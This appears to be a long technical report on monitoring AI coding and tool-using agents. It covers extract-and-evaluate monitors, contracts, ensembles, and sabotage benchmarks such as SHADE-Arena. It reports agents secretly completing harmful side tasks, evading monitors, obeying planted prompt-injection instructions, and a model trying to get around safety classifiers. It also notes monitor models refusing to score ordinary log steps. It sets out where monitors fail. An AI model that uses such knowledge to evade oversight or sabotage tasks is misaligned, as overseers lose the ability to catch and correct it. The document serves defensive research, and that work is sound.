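Total variation distance (TV) measures how different the records of good and bad behaviour are. It is 0 if both produce the same records equally often, and 1 if they never produce the same record. At 0.4, even a perfect reader can't tell good from bad with more than 70% accuracy. The same problem arises in checking whether an agent behaves differently when it believes someone is watching, because one run contains only one of the two behaviours.

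In such cases, the auditor has to run the task again under changed conditions. Models scored 90.0% when Xu gave them a second run and a rule for comparing it with the first, but only 50.4%, no better than guessing, when they just imagined the second run.

#### Why one reading loses detail

The simplest problem is that a long run may not fit into the monitor's input. Liu and colleagues couldn't test one existing monitor because its 4,096-token limit was too small for a complete case. Another, AgentDoG, received shortened records in 17.3% of the Claude Code cases and 42.2% of the Codex cases. Those runs averaged only about 25 tool calls. As with a summary, the missing text may include something the user prohibited.

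A monitor can also miss evidence in its input. In another of Xu's tests, an assistant sometimes gave a value of the wrong kind, such as a blood group in place of a delivery address. A 20-line program found every such case, but nine language models averaged a balanced accuracy of only 60.9%. In a related test, the models averaged 58.9% when asked a general question and 83.8% when told to check whether the value was of the right kind.

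Answering a general question about a 200-call run requires many more comparisons. The monitor may need to compare call 180 with a restriction in the user's first message, or a claim in the report with a test result from an hour earlier. It then has to reduce its findings to one verdict, which can easily omit a small deviation. Jia and colleagues' single judge likewise missed most low-impact errors.

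Reading more of the record doesn't necessarily help a monitor catch runs that only seem to fit the task. He et al. compared existing monitors that read one step, three steps or the full record, and all three had an F1 near zero on such runs. The full-record monitor came from a different project than the other two, and all three looked for general safety risks, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of length. It is still uncertain how quickly a monitor's recall falls as a run gets longer.

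*Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* favors fixed rules partly because language models judge inconsistently. For questions that such rules can't settle, an auditor can ask a model one narrow question at a time and require it to cite the log record behind each answer, or split the reading among several models.

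## Monitors built in stages and ensembles

Splitting a long run among several model calls gives each call less text to read or a narrower question to answer. Some designs summarise the whole run in layers, while others pick out a few steps and judge only those. An ensemble combines several monitors' answers to the same question.

### Summaries of summaries

*Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, February 2025) described how Anthropic looked for misuse of a Claude model that could operate a computer. Some misuse can't be seen in any single exchange. For example, a user who asks the model to click a button may be testing a website or running a click farm, which cheats advertisers with fake clicks.

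Anthropic's system has two layers. First, a model summarizes what the user wanted and what happened in each exchange, condensing what can be hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and images into a few hundred. Then a model reads many of these summaries together, usually all from one user, and writes a report that describes the overall pattern, assigns a level of harm, and cites supporting exchanges. Reviewers who agreed that a report looked worrying then read the cited exchanges and a random sample of others. The random sample is a useful check because the model could have cited unrepresentative exchanges.

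Anthropic staff judged 96% of the first-layer summaries accurate enough for deciding whether the use was harmful, and 98% complete enough. The reports were harder to assess because they contain broader inferences. Sumers and colleagues compared the reports' harm levels with human verdicts but published no recall or false positive rate.

An auditor can apply the same method to a single run. In *Stress Testing Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Against Covert Misalignment* (2026), a monitor reads the run in segments, summarising each one and scoring how suspicious the agent's behaviour has been so far. In later calls, the monitor merges the summaries and gives a new score.

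These later calls don't receive the agent's commands, so they can't recover a detail that a summary left out. "The agent backed up the database" would be a true summary whether the copy went to the company's backup server or to a stranger's. The chance of a serious gap also grows with the number of summaries. If each of 20 summaries independently had a 98% chance of being complete enough, about a third of runs would have a serious gap in at least one.

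### Extracting the suspicious steps

An extract-and-evaluate monitor uses two model calls. The first, the extractor, reads the whole run and selects the steps that need a closer look. The second, the evaluator, receives only the user's task and those steps in their original wording, and gives the suspicion score.

In 2025, Aether, an AI safety research group, tried splitting a monitor into two calls after noticing that a single monitor would often quote incriminating passages from an agent's reasoning and then give the agent a very low suspicion score anyway. Asking the monitor to quote the passages before scoring made no significant difference, but passing the quotes to a separate call for scoring did. With GPT-4.1 mini in both roles and a false positive rate of 1%, recall was 12 percentage points higher on average than with the best earlier monitor. The gain was 18.2 points on subtle sabotage,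 and there was none on obvious sabotage.

The evaluator also had new instructions, including an explicit scale for the scores, so separating the stages wasn't the only change. But the single monitor still performed far worse than the two-stage version after Aether rewrote the single monitor's instructions. A stronger evaluator, GPT-4.1, increased the overall gain to 27.3 points.

This experiment provides limited evidence. Aether corrected its first results because of bugs in its code, though its main conclusions did not change. The tasks were also single pieces of Python code, which give an extractor little to search through. Aether warned that in a long agent run, the extractor might select more irrelevant behaviour, and the evaluator might not have enough context to recognise it as harmless.

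### Adding evidence to the log

In *Back to Basics*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) tested the method on longer runs and changed what the monitor reads. Before the extractor starts, ordinary software annotates steps in the action log using a graph of how the steps are connected, two security scanners, and a contract that states what the user's task permits.

#### From commands to effects

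The software first works out what each command does. It divides the run into numbered steps, each containing one tool call and its result. It then splits each shell command into parts and interprets each part according to the program it calls. Other parsers handle file edits, short Python programs, tests and searches. For each step, the software lists the effects in a standard vocabulary, such as "reads a file" or "installs a package", along with the file or other object affected.

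This translation can be wrong because the parser and the shell may interpret the same text differently. In *ParseGap*, Li (2026) compared the command checkers of eight coding agents with what the shell did. Every checker allowed some commands whose effects broke the policy.

Li proposes translating the command once into a structured plan and executing that plan directly, so that the shell never interprets the text a second time. However, the translator accepts only part of the shell's language. In a test with ten models, agents completed 74 of 100 harmless tasks under this system and 93 without it. Smaller models accounted for most of the difference.

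A parsing mistake does less damage in an audit after the run because the monitor has the exact command next to the note, though the note may still mislead it. The parser also can't determine an effect that depends on a file it hasn't seen, as with the "make clean" command described earlier.

#### One harmless run with all three aids

In this invented example, a user asks an agent to write a script called backup.sh that copies the orders database to /backup, run it once, and put the result in report.txt.

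| Step | Action and result | Effects | Notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `ls /srv/shop`; result: orders.db, config.example | Lists a folder | None |
| 2 | `cat /srv/shop/config.example`; the result includes a made-up API key | Reads a file | Scanner: possible key in the result |
| 3 | write_file backup.sh, containing `cp /srv/shop/orders.db /backup/` | Writes a file | Graph: step 4 runs this file |
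| 4 | `chmod +x backup.sh && ./backup.sh`; no output | Makes a file executable; runs it | Graph: step 3 wrote this file |
| 5 | `apt-get install -y sqlite3 && sqlite3 /backup/orders.db "PRAGMA integrity_check"`; result: ok | Installs a package; checks a database | Graph: step 5 reads a file in /backup. Contract: the task names no package to install |
| 6 | write_file report.txt, "Backup completed and checked" | Writes a file | None |

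The graph connects steps with the files, packages and outside resources they use. When one step writes a file and another runs it, the software links the two steps. Here, a monitor can follow the link from step 4 to the script's contents in step 3. In a long run, steps linked this way could be a hundred calls apart. *AgentArmor* (2025) had already turned agents' runs into graphs of this kind, one for the order of execution and another for the movement of data.

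The scanners are existing security programs that search for patterns in text. Gitleaks searches for passwords and keys, so it flags the sample key in step 2. It has no way to detect that the key is fake or that the agent did nothing with it. YARA, which malware researchers use, checks each step together with the two before it against sixteen rules, which cover things like firewall changes and programs that start automatically. Nothing in this run should match them.

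A model writes the contract from the user's task alone, as with Shavit's intent graph. The contract lists permitted operations and the objects they apply to, rather than the tools for each goal. Here it might permit reading orders.db, creating and running backup.sh, and writing to /backup and report.txt. Ben-Levi and colleagues instruct the model to interpret tasks narrowly, so a request to inspect firewall settings lets the agent read them but not change them.

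Ordinary code then compares each effect with the contract. It flags the package in step 5, which the agent installed only to check the copy. The code drops or merges minor findings to avoid flooding the log. It groups repeated serious findings about the same effect into a card that records what happened, which part of the task applies, and whether the agent later reversed the effect.

The extractor receives the whole log with the notes in place, plus two indexes at the end. For each step the extractor selects, the evaluator gets the exact call and result, the note, and the card if one exists. In this example, the evaluator should give a low score because the key was only a sample and the package served the user's purpose. An auditor looking for deviations might still record the installation.

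#### What else a contract can contain

The contract in *Back to Basics* specifies what the agent may do, so an auditor can't use it to detect skipped steps. *TraceGrant* (2026) uses a contract with four parts, called MAY, MUST, BIND and VERIFY. MUST lists the queries, effects and outputs that the task requires, and how they depend on one another. For the backup task, MUST could require the agent to run the script and then write the report. An auditor could then detect a skipped step even if the agent's plan also omitted it.

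*Agenra* (2026) adds limits on how often the agent may take an action. Each action must satisfy both the user's permissions and a separate limit set for the application. If the user permits two emails but the application's limit is one, Agenra rejects the second. An email to two recipients counts as two sends, even if both addresses are the same.

### What the added evidence achieved

Ben-Levi and colleagues tested their system on 1,037 bad runs and 620 harmless ones. In the bad runs, Claude Opus 4.6 carried out an ordinary system-administration task and a hidden harmful one. The runs contained none of the agent's reasoning and were particularly hard to catch. (The next section explains how researchers build such test sets.)

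The monitors were six cheap models: GLM-4.5-Air, GPT-4.1 mini, MiniMax-M2.5, Qwen3.6-Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini. Each was used as a single action-only monitor, as a plain extract-and-evaluate monitor, and as an extract-and-evaluate monitor with notes.

The version with notes had the highest AUROC for all six models and the highest recall at a 5% false positive rate for five of them. Compared with plain extract-and-evaluate, the notes raised recall by up to 19 percentage points for the weakest models and up to 8 points for the others. Qwen3.6-Flash did best, with a recall of 51.8%. At that threshold, it would catch about 537 of the bad runs, miss 500 and flag 31 harmless ones.

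The notes added only 16% to 19% to the text that the monitors read, and writing the contract took about 2,500 more input tokens. But the plain version read 33,000 to 41,000 tokens per run, far less than the 200,000 in the previous section's example of a 200-call run. The extractor also has to read the whole run in one pass. A run too long for that would need several extractors working on separate segments, which the study didn't test.

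The comparison may somewhat overstate the benefit of the notes. The researchers refined the instructions on separate runs, keeping only changes that improved the complete system's recall. The plain version got the same instructions without the parts about notes, so nobody had tuned them for it. The action-only monitor had entirely different instructions, so it is hard to tell how much of its disadvantage came from reading the run in a single stage.

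#### Four ways to miss a bad run

To find out why monitors fail, the researchers took 200 missed bad runs from each plain extract-and-evaluate monitor, 1,200 in all. Claude Opus 5 classified each failure after reading the monitor's reasoning and a description of the hidden task.

| Failure | What the monitor did | Missed runs | Caught with notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection failure | Didn't mention the harmful effect at all | 621 | 149 (24.0%) |
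| Partial detection | Found only some parts of it | 34 | 7 (20.6%) |
| Rationalisation | Described the effect but accepted an innocent explanation | 273 | 63 (23.1%) |
| Calibration failure | Described the effect and settled on no innocent explanation, but gave too low a score | 272 | 86 (31.6%) |

With the notes, the monitors caught 305 of the 1,200 runs, or about a quarter. The table includes only runs that the monitors missed at first, so it doesn't show whether the notes made them miss any that they had previously caught.

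Detection failures became much rarer with the notes, but many of the runs that had been detection failures became rationalisations or calibration failures instead of catches. In bad runs where the harmful step was known, the GPT-4.1 mini extractor selected that step 66.6% of the time without notes and 90.7% with them. The Qwen3.6-Flash extractor improved from 93.6% to 96.9%. Qwen's evaluator therefore almost always received the harmful step, yet it scored only about half of the bad runs high enough to catch them.

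Part of the difficulty may be that the evaluator has to judge both whether the user authorised an effect and whether the agent seemed malicious or deceptive. Under its instructions, an unauthorised action that could plausibly be an honest attempt to do the task must score below 75 out of 100, even if it caused real harm. That makes sense for a monitor designed to find sabotage, but an auditor who also wants to catch overeager actions should look at the contract's findings directly and not rely on the final score.

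#### Which aid helps most

Ben-Levi and colleagues also removed the aids one at a time on a smaller set of 200 bad and 200 harmless runs. The figures are recall at a 5% false positive rate.

| Material removed | GPT-4.1 mini | Qwen3.6-Flash | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 51% | 43% |
| Everything related to the graph | 18% | 43% | 32% |
| Scanner flags | 20% | 48% | 42% |
| Everything related to the contract | 19% | 45% | 47% |

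The graph seems to help two of the monitors most, but these differences are uncertain. With 200 harmless runs, a 5% false positive rate means ten false alarms, so a few unusual runs can move the threshold and change the recall. The study gives good evidence that the notes as a whole help, but little evidence of how much each aid contributes.

More capable models did not always write better contracts. Qwen3.6-Flash had the same recall with contracts from GPT-5.6 Sol as with contracts from GPT-4.1 mini, a far less capable model. Several other strong models failed to produce usable contracts.

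Another experiment added a short analysis of how the agent might be trying to mislead the monitor. A version with a sceptical tone raised GPT-5.4 mini's recall from 43% to 60% but lowered GPT-4.1 mini's from 18% to 14%. A neutral version raised GPT-4.1 mini's recall to 31%. Weaker monitors may be less able to tell whether a warning applies to the run.

*AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026) found that requiring a monitor to produce evidence could also sharply increase false alarms, apparently because monitors read too much into passages that were easy to quote. An extractor in *Back to Basics* must select at least ten steps even from a harmless run, or every step if there are fewer than ten. The researchers therefore tell it to choose examples of careful compliance when it finds nothing suspicious.

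The notes depend on fixed rules, and an agent that knew the rules might avoid triggering them. The researchers suggest also running a monitor without notes, so that in the worst case the operator would still have about that monitor's performance.

#### Paying for a better evaluator

An operator with a limited budget can use a stronger model for just one of the two stages. Ben-Levi and colleagues started with GPT-4.1 mini as both extractor and evaluator, then replaced one or the other. All of these monitors had the notes.

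| Extractor | Evaluator | AUROC | Recall at a 5% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4.1 mini | 0.68 | 18% |
| Qwen3.6-Flash | GPT-4.1 mini | 0.71 | 31% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Qwen3.6-Flash | 0.79 | 46% |
| Qwen3.6-Flash | Qwen3.6-Flash | 0.81 | 51% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | GPT-4.1 mini | 0.68 | 21% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-5.4 mini | 0.80 | 35% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | GPT-5.4 mini | 0.81 | 43% |

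Upgrading only the evaluator to Qwen3.6-Flash closed 84% of the AUROC gap to a monitor that used that model throughout. With GPT-5.4 mini, the same change closed 91% of the gap. Upgrading only the extractor closed 21% of the gap with Qwen3.6-Flash and none of it with GPT-5.4 mini. Upgrading only the evaluator also limits how much the stronger model has to read, since the evaluator usually reads about ten steps while the extractor reads the whole run.

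The extractor matters more when monitors are judged by recall at a fixed false positive rate. By that measure, upgrading the extractor closed 39% of the gap with Qwen3.6-Flash and 12% with GPT-5.4 mini, while upgrading the evaluator closed 85% and 68%. The notes also make extraction easier. In Aether's experiment, which had no notes, a better extractor raised the gain on subtle sabotage from 18.2 to 27.8 points, and a better evaluator raised it to 38.1 points.

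### Saving the expensive check for doubtful cases

Stages can also reduce the work of checking actions before they run. Auto mode uses a fast filter and a slower second check. *CARE* (2026) starts with fixed rules instead and calls a language model only when the rules give an uncertain result.

In one example, an agent copies a finished build to another machine with the command rsync. CARE's rules give the command 0.40 for its type of action, because it uses the network, and 0.75 for matching a pattern about transfers between machines. The file paths and the structure of the command get 0. The weighted total is

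0.3 × 0.40 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.345

This falls between the thresholds for allowing and blocking, so CARE asks a model, which allows the transfer.

Apollo Research's *Watcher*, a monitoring product for coding agents, has three stages. More than 60 built-in rules handle common cases. A small model then evaluates actions the rules don't settle, and a larger model evaluates any that the small model can't confidently approve. The larger model receives more of the conversation and the user's recent decisions. According to Apollo Research, most safe actions pass the first two stages in under two seconds, and the whole system typically adds 1% to 5% to the time a session takes.

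The small model receives only the user's last message. If the user said "don't touch the live database" in an earlier message, the small model may approve an action that the larger one would have blocked, unless a rule escalates it. Watcher also has a separate monitor that periodically reads a longer stretch of the session in the background. It could detect the violation, though perhaps too late to prevent it.

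### Ensembles

An ensemble can catch more bad runs than any one member does alone, but the result depends on how it combines their verdicts. Suppose three monitors each catch half of the bad runs and flag 5% of the harmless ones, and their errors are independent.

| The ensemble raises an alarm if | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Any monitor flags the run | 1 − 0.5³ = 87.5% | 1 − 0.95³ = 14.3% |
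| At least two flag it | 50% | 0.7% |
| All three flag it | 0.5³ = 12.5% | 0.05³ = 0.01% |

The ensemble that catches 87.5% of harmful runs also raises nearly three times as many false alarms as a single monitor. For its false positive rate to stay at 5%, each monitor could flag only about 1.7% of harmless runs, and at that stricter threshold each would probably catch fewer than half of the harmful ones.

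Real monitors also share blind spots. Suppose three monitors each catch half of all bad runs, but none can detect 30% of them. Each monitor must then catch 71.4% of the detectable runs. If their errors on those runs are independent, together they catch 0.7 × (1 − 0.286³), or about 68% of all bad runs, instead of the 87.5% they would catch if their errors were independent on every bad run. A fourth monitor with the same blind spot could add less than two percentage points.

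#### Asking the same monitor again

The simplest ensemble runs one monitor several times. Ben-Levi and colleagues had the evaluator score the same selected steps five times, averaged the scores, and reset the threshold to keep the false positive rate at 5%. Recall rose from 18% to 22% for GPT-4.1 mini, from 51% to 60% for Qwen3.6-Flash, and from 43% to 49% for GPT-5.4 mini.

These gains are much smaller than the 37.5 points in the first example, partly because the researchers didn't allow more false alarms. The five passes also came from one model reading the same evidence, so averaging them reduces random variation in the scores but doesn't correct a mistake the model makes every time. Even so, a nine-point gain for Qwen3.6-Flash is worth rereading about ten steps.

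#### Combining different models

Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026) had 16 models rate, on a scale of 1 to 10, the severity of problems in 2,904 coding runs. Averaging the ratings of different models worked better than averaging repeated ratings from one model. Some models tend to rate too severely and others too leniently, so their errors partly cancel out.

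Errors cancelled less when the combined models came from the same developer. The correlation between errors reached 0.78 for pairs of Claude models and 0.76 for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, though Gemini models showed no comparable pattern. All of the best ensembles combined models from different developers. The best group of three correlated only slightly better with the reference ratings than the best single model, Claude Opus 4.8 (0.92 versus 0.90).

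Even this may be optimistic, because Apollo Research chose and tested its ensembles on the same runs. The reference ratings also came from several models reviewing each run in stages, so an average of several models might agree with them partly because the two methods are similar.

Jha (2026), in *Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity*, is more sceptical of ensembles. The study used 24 open-weight monitors from nine model families to find deliberate flaws in short programs. It scored them with a version of AUROC limited to false positive rates up to 10%, on which random guessing scores 0.05. The best single monitor, chosen on separate data, scored 0.733 on new programs. The best selected group of three scored 0.723, and groups chosen to disagree as much as possible did far worse.

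Jha's explanation for this is that good monitors tend to agree because they find the same real flaws, while weak monitors often disagree because each makes different mistakes. Choosing monitors for their disagreement can therefore mean choosing bad ones. Combining monitors from different families gave no detectable advantage once the monitors were equally capable.

An earlier study that Jha described was much more favourable to ensembles. In it, 94.6% of varied five-monitor ensembles built from GPT-4.1 mini beat a single call to the stronger GPT-4.1 at about the same cost. Much of the difference arises because Jha compares an ensemble with its own best member, a harder test than comparing it with one fixed monitor. When Jha used a fixed monitor instead, ensembles showed a clear gain too.

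Apollo Research's results don't necessarily contradict Jha's either. Averaging can correct for one model being too strict and another too lenient, but it can't add an ability that all the models lack. Jha's monitors had at most 32 billion parameters and looked only at single pieces of code, so the result may not apply to stronger monitors reading long runs. An operator should still test an ensemble against its best member before paying for the others. Changing the instructions may be a cheaper improvement, since Jha found that one model's score ranged from 0.069 to 0.228 depending on its instructions.

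#### Giving monitors different evidence

Monitors that read the same false information can all make the same mistake, even if they are different models. Zanolini (2026), in *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*, studied this with an agent that pays invoices. Three monitors that all check a payment against the same forged email may all approve it. If one monitor reads the email, another reads the company's own record of the supplier, and a third reads the supplier's website, the forgery reaches only the first.

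Zanolini tested twelve small monitors, with models from four families checking each of three sources. The most successful rule approved a payment only if the approving monitors had read at least two different sources. It blocked 0.9% of correct payments, while the best vote-counting rule, which was equally safe, blocked 7.4%. Under one attack, all the approvals came from monitors that had read the same source, so no rule using only these twelve monitors could withstand every attack in the test. Adding a program that compared the payment's details with the records solved this for the attacks Zanolini had measured.

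The results cover only payments, where companies already keep independent records. If several monitors read one coding agent's action log, they would all miss whatever the log omits, such as the effects of a script. An operator could instead give one monitor the log and another a comparison of the project's files before and after the run. An independent record of what the user authorised is harder to find, because the user's own messages are often the only record.

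## Sabotage benchmarks and what weaker monitors miss

To measure a monitor's recall, researchers need runs in which they already know what the agent did wrong. Ordinary use produces very few. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, monitoring of the model's internal use caught it trying to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions, or to reach a service illegitimately, in fewer than one in 10,000 monitored responses. Researchers therefore instruct agents to misbehave in simulated workplaces.

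### Building runs with known sabotage

In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) gave agents ordinary tasks and the tools to do them. In the harmful version of each task, the agent's instructions also contained a hidden side task that the user had not asked for. The harmless version contained only the ordinary task. Because both versions share the same ordinary task, a monitor can't score well just by flagging every bank transfer, for example. The researchers used 14 scenarios from the benchmark SHADE-Arena, described below, and ran each version 25 times, for 700 runs per agent. With BashArena, a larger benchmark, they had 628 tasks with four side tasks each.

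An agent may do honest work for a long time before it starts on the side task, or never start, so its instructions alone don't show which steps were harmful. A second model that knew about the side task labelled every step. The researchers counted the first step it marked as sabotage and all later steps as harmful. They counted all earlier steps as harmless, as well as every step of the harmless runs. They discarded runs in which the agent had received a side task but the labelling model found no work on it.

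If sabotage begins at step 32 of a 40-step run, the last nine steps would all count as bad, even if some were ordinary work. This can lower the score of a monitor that correctly passes the ordinary steps, and raise the score of one that flags an obvious transfer at step 32 and then keeps flagging the next eight steps because of it.

For each step, the monitor received the user's task, the agent's messages and tool calls up to that point, and the results of the earlier calls. It did not receive the agent's reasoning, the agent's hidden instructions or the result of the call it was judging. Hollinsworth and colleagues call this an action-only monitor, although it could read the agent's messages, which Claude Code's auto mode removes.

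### SHADE-Arena

SHADE-Arena (SHADE stands for Subtle Harmful Agent Detection & Evaluation) began in 2025 with 17 pairs of main and side tasks, which take about 25 steps on average. In one, a user asks the agent to find out from emails how much the user owes several friends and pay them. The side task is to send $5,000 to a stranger. In another, the agent updates a company's spam filters and secretly makes the email system delete warnings about unauthorised logins.

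According to Anthropic's announcement of the benchmark, the monitor isn't told about the side task. It reads what the agent wrote during the run and gives a suspicion score out of 100, and a score of 80 or more counts as catching the agent. The agent succeeds only if it completes both tasks without being caught.

That success rate is limited evidence of how well monitors work, because an agent can fail without being caught. With Claude 3.6 Sonnet as the monitor, the most successful agent, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a success rate of 27%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had 15%. Scale AI, which helped develop the benchmark, attributes most of the failures to poor execution, such as inventing a password-like key instead of finding the real one. When agents didn't also have to complete the ordinary task, the strongest ones completed the side task without being caught almost 60% of the time.

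The monitors of 2025 were not good enough for practical use. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of them, would have had to flag more than 20% of the harmless runs to catch 80% of the sabotage. The best monitors still did better than a group of people who spent more than an hour and a half reading the same records. Monitors improved a lot when Anthropic also let them read the agents' reasoning, because many agents couldn't avoid mentioning the side task there. Claude Opus 4 revealed it in every example the researchers studied.

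### Results for models of 2026

Anthropic has continued to report SHADE-Arena results for new models. The table gives the share of attempts in which an agent using extended thinking (a setting that lets it reason at length) sabotaged the task without being caught. The February figure comes from VentureBeat's account of Anthropic's system card, and the April figures from *Covert Capabilities*, a third-party summary.

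| Published | Agent | Undetected sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 18% |
| April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0–3% |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | about 4–5% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | roughly 4–5% |

Only results from the same document can safely be compared, so these numbers do not form a trend. The result for Opus 4.6 fell from 18% to at most 3% in two months, probably because the test changed, not the model. Anthropic also says that Opus 5's July result was well below Mythos Preview's, although both have the same figure in the table.

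Comparisons within a single document suggest that newer models have become somewhat better at avoiding detection. Opus 5 did moderately better than earlier Opus models. Zvi Mowshowitz noted in his blog post *Claude Opus 4.6* that extended thinking used to make models give themselves away by mentioning the side task, and that Opus 4.6 was much better at avoiding this.

The July test had 24 tasks and didn't require the agent to complete the ordinary task, so it is more comparable to the 2025 result of almost 60% than to the 27%. But the 2025 monitor was a much older model and by default couldn't read the reasoning. The undetected cases were also concentrated in a few tasks, so a monitor with a low average miss rate can still fail regularly on one kind of sabotage.

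Anthropic also used LinuxArena, a benchmark that Redwood Research and EquiStamp developed for agents working in high-stakes software systems. The monitor, Opus 4.6, was weaker than the agent, Opus 5, but could read everything the agent wrote, including its reasoning. Opus 5 completed the side task more often than other recent Opus models, but the monitor caught nearly all of these attempts, and fewer than 1% of attempts succeeded undetected. This was true whether or not the monitor used extended thinking. Mythos Preview escaped detection much more often. The Opus 5 result suggests that a weaker monitor can work well under these conditions, although Anthropic gave no false positive rate with it.

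### How much monitors miss without the reasoning

Hollinsworth and colleagues report both rates for monitors that couldn't read the agent's reasoning. These are some of their results on BashArena, with each monitor's threshold set to flag 1% of harmless steps.

| Agent | Monitor | AUROC | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.976 | 35% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | The same model as the agent | 0.957 | 42% |
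| Nemotron-3 Ultra | Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.967 | 51% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | The same model as the agent | 0.866 | None |
| Kimi K3 | Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.967 | 48% |
| Kimi K3 | The same model as the agent | 0.978 | 76% |

Despite an AUROC of 0.976, Haiku missed 65% of the bad steps in Qwen's runs at this threshold, and about half of those in the other agents' runs. Nemotron gave the maximum score to just over 1% of its own harmless steps, so no threshold could keep its false positive rate down to 1%. Weakness is therefore only part of the problem, since a monitor as capable as the agent can also miss many bad steps.

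A monitor that misses one step may still catch the run at another, but false alarms also add up over a run. If errors are independent, a 1% false-alarm rate per step would produce at least one false alarm in nearly half of harmless runs of 66 steps, the average length of Qwen's runs.

Haiku 5.5 also labelled the steps. It had a description of the side task while labelling, but any misunderstanding it repeated as a monitor would make its results look better. The researchers audited the labels with a second model.

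Some monitors also refused to score steps. On SHADE-Arena, Claude Opus 5.5 refused to score about 16% of the steps in Qwen's runs. On BashArena, GPT-6.1 Sol refused, or its provider blocked the request, for 16% of the same agent's steps. The researchers counted refusals and blocks as alarms. For Opus 5.5, these affected 4.8% of the harmless steps, so it couldn't meet a 1% limit on false positives. At a 5% limit, it caught 63% of the bad steps, compared with 73% for the much smaller Haiku and 77% for Sol. Before choosing the most capable model available, operators should check how often it refuses to read their own logs, especially if their agents do security work.

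The researchers focused mainly on probes, small classifiers that read an agent's internal activity instead of its text. After each step, the software added a question such as whether the agent had worked towards a hidden side task, and compared the probe's scores for the answers "yes" and "no". One type of probe caught 73% of the bad steps in Qwen's runs, 66% in Nemotron's and 92% in Kimi's, again while flagging 1% of the harmless ones. Probes require access to the agent's internal activity, which most organisations that buy a closed model don't have. The results also don't show whether the text monitors overlooked evidence in the text or the text contained none.

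### Why weaker monitors miss evidence

In *The Window Is in the Reasoning*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026) designed an experiment that can distinguish between these two explanations. They used the AgentDojo benchmark, as Shavit did, to test how early a monitor could detect from an agent's reasoning that the agent would obey a planted instruction. Most of their agents were small models, mainly Qwen3-8B.

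They first replayed a run up to the moment when the agent read the planted instruction, and let it continue several times from there. When the agent could reason before acting, it often obeyed in some of these continuations and not in others. The researchers then took each of these runs, cut the reasoning off at 30%, 50% or 70% of its length, and had the agent continue four times from that point. If it obeyed all four times, the text written so far had more or less settled the matter. The share of continuations in which the agent obeyed serves as a forecast of what the original run did, and the AUROC of that forecast is an estimate of the best that any reader of the text could achieve. (With only four continuations, the estimate is probably slightly low.)

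The two weaker monitors were GPT-4o and DeepSeek-v4-flash with its own reasoning switched off. They read the same partial reasoning and estimated the chance that the agent would obey. Their AUROC was 0.09 to 0.28 below the estimated limit, and the gap was statistically significant in all 15 comparisons. On banking tasks, with 30% of the reasoning available, they scored 0.50 and 0.53, close to chance, while the estimated limit was 0.78.

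Most of the monitors' misses came from misreading evidence they had been given. In 33 runs on the banking tasks, the agent had in effect settled on obeying the planted instruction by halfway through its reasoning. Both monitors scored nine of these runs below 30 out of 100, although in seven of the nine the agent had already discussed the instruction. In one, the agent mistook the instruction for a note from the user and wavered between it and the user's real request. Both monitors gave this run the lowest possible score, but every continuation ended with the agent redirecting a scheduled payment to the attacker.

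Three stronger monitors, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek-v4-flash with reasoning switched on, came much closer to the limit. They were 0.03 to 0.17 below it, and the difference was significant in only three of 18 comparisons. The DeepSeek result is encouraging for operators on a budget, because one of the weaker monitors was the same model with reasoning switched off.

Telling the non-reasoning DeepSeek monitor to predict the agent's next tool call before giving a score also helped, and is very easy to try. It shrank the monitor's gap on the banking tasks from 0.22–0.25 to 0.08–0.11. Perhaps making a prediction forces the monitor to work out where the agent's reasoning is heading, instead of reacting to whether the agent sounds suspicious.

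#### Evidence that isn't in the text

Monitors that read the reasoning more carefully will still miss some attacks. In another banking run, while looking for last month's bill, the agent concluded that the user's message was unclear and might be a test. It didn't mention a password or the planted instruction, but it then changed the account's password as the attacker wanted. All four continuations did the same. Every monitor that read the reasoning scored this run near zero.

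The check that did catch it lets the agent continue several times in a simulated copy of its environment and has a model judge the resulting tool calls. With GPT-5 as the judge, this came within 0.01 to 0.04 of the limit, even though GPT-5 wasn't given the planted instruction. With GPT-4o as the judge, the gap was 0.17 to 0.38, because GPT-4o couldn't distinguish planted calls from ones the user had requested. Giving GPT-4o the planted instruction reduced the gap to at most 0.06. So some of a weaker monitor's misses are failures to recognise a bad action that is in its input. The check also takes a lot of compute, since each one requires several continuations and judgements.

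These results come from one benchmark, with only 32 to 39 starting points in each setting, and the monitors that read the reasoning all had the same basic instructions. Better instructions might close more of the gap. But the researchers told those monitors what the planted instruction said, which a monitor in real use wouldn't know, and the agents weren't trying to hide anything. For both reasons, weaker monitors could well do worse against sabotage.

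#### High scores from recognising risky tasks

Jia and colleagues also found that the usual way of calculating AUROC can hide this weakness. Suppose an agent performs two tasks ten times each, and obeys a planted instruction in nine runs of the first task and one run of the second. A monitor scores every run of the first task 80 and every run of the second 20, so it can't distinguish a bad run from a harmless run of the same task. Of the 100 possible pairs of a bad run and a harmless one, the monitor ranks 81 correctly and one wrongly, and 18 are ties. Each tie counts as half, so the AUROC is (81 + 9) / 100, or 0.90.

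If the researchers compared only runs of the same task, the AUROC would be 0.5. They recommend also reporting this stricter figure, which requires several runs of each task, some bad and some harmless. The paired versions in SHADE-Arena can supply these runs.

Repeated runs also matter when a monitor has to predict what an agent will do. With reasoning switched on, two runs from the same starting point had the same outcome in only 65% to 94% of cases, depending on the agent and tasks. A label from one run may therefore record an unlikely outcome, and a monitor that predicted the likely one would be marked wrong. A monitor that judges a finished run doesn't have this problem, because the label describes what happened in that run.

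### What sabotage tests cannot establish

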